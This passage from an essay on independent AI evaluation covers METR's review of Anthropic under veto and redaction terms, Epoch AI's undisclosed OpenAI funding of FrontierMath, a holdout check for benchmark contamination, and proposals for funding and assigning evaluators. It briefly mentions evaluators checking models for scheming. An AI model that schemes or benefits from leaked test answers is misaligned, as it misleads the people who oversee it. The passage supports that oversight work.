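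Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording in response to comments but none of its conclusions. The review is better evidence of METR's honesty than a favourable one would have been, since METR had something to lose by writing it. But this doesn't show that the veto was harmless, because METR knew about it while writing, and if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

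Anthropic gave up the veto for later work. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices and can publish their conclusions without its approval, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still demand redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

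The table compares METR's publications under the old and new terms.

| METR's publication | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review of risks from automated R&D, 5 November | Redaction | METR described any removal that mattered to its conclusions |
| Assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, 5 November | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

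Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's November assessment but nothing from the October review, even though it had more power over the October review. This is probably because METR learned much more under the new terms. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, while the November assessment drew on extensive private data. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

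The new terms gave METR more information but left readers unable to check much of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on missing evidence. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who suspect that METR chose the interpretation that suited Anthropic can't examine that evidence and judge for themselves.

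Even under the new terms, METR disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, failed in a different way. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a test of new and very hard mathematics problems, which were unpublished so that models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%.

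OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back. The contract barred Epoch AI from publicly revealing the connection without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the benchmark's November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. It then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or had access to the solutions.

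Fortune (2025) reported that a contractor for Epoch AI objected in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. According to The Decoder, the contractor wrote that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the FrontierMath problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Most had believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

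The contract can't explain all of the secrecy, because it didn't stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more. Had they known, some might have refused to help an AI company improve its models, or asked for a higher fee. The secrecy also left outsiders unable to judge how independent the evaluation behind o3's score was.

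None of this shows that the score was wrong. Re-checks in Gujarat showed that auditors had reported false numbers, whereas Epoch AI was criticized for leaving out facts people needed to interpret a number. Epoch AI could still test any model on the problems and publish the results, so the arrangement restricted what people knew about the test more than what Epoch AI could report about models.

Epoch AI's main technical remedy resembles a re-check. Epoch was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, that would suggest it had benefited from seeing the answers. The check can catch large distortions but is poor at catching small ones, because a model with a true success rate of 25% on such problems would get 7 to 18 of the 50 right (14% to 36%) about 95% of the time.

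Epoch AI also promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start, to both the public and contributors. It still does paid work for AI companies, though it says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Disclosure would have prevented most of the anger over FrontierMath, but it would have done little in Gujarat, where the plants, the auditors and the regulator all knew who was paying and agreed that the audits were unreliable.

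### Could AI evaluation copy Gujarat?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, a large consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that there were no standards yet for this kind of work. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which it defines as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it. Accenture has so many other clients that it could easily survive losing Anthropic, but the managers who won the contract may still want to renew it.

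A pool would help only if no developer could threaten it by leaving. If developers paid $20 million a year into a voluntary fund and one of them supplied $16 million, every evaluator would know that the fund would lose 80% of its money if that company left. A compulsory fee, set by a formula and collected by a government, would avoid this problem. Public money would avoid it too, though a government that hopes to attract AI companies may also not want to hear bad news.

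Who receives the money for evaluations is a separate question from who provides it. The Oxford proposal *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four approaches: governments can develop tests themselves, work with contractors or give grants to outside groups, or companies can develop their own. It offers nine criteria for choosing among them and recommends measures to support a market in evaluation. Companies that build their own tests have the clearest conflict of interest, but they also know their models best. The Gujarat case suggests that relying on a market is risky if the companies under evaluation are the customers.

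Random assignment would go further than anything Anthropic has announced, but the main obstacle is finding evaluators with the right expertise. Pollution readings take training, yet 42 firms did audits in the experiment's first year. Far fewer groups can evaluate a leading AI model. METR lists around 30 technical staff, and Barnes has said that fundraising partly limits its recruitment because AI companies offer such high pay. SecureBio, which Anthropic also uses, specialises in biological risks, so a random draw that assigned it to study automated research and METR to study viruses would be fair but not very useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

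One answer is to choose evaluators at random from those qualified in a particular subject and keep them in place for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as in finance. This would suit AI, because an evaluator might need months to understand a developer's systems. The drawback is that people who share an office for years tend to become friends, which could make evaluators less independent. Accreditation could widen the pool by setting out what new groups must be able to do, but somebody would have to write the missing standards first, and very demanding ones could leave only METR and one or two others eligible.

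Re-checking looks like the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests and compare the scores. This would work for questions such as how often a model completes a task, but much less well for METR's hardest judgements, where honest experts can interpret the same evidence differently. Tying pay to agreement between evaluators could penalize those who honestly disagree, as it can with raters.

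Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. Nobody can make a similar calculation for AI, because the benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened. But even an evaluation costing several million dollars would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

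Evaluators also need access, which is harder to buy. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which Apollo Research published in September 2026, calls for evaluators inside companies to test specific claims and report publicly. A day later, Apollo argued that these evaluators need deep and lasting access to check for scheming. Anthropic says that it and other companies have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators or auditors. A pledge gives evaluators less protection than a law would. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, about 30% of the plants in the experiment didn't submit one in a given year.
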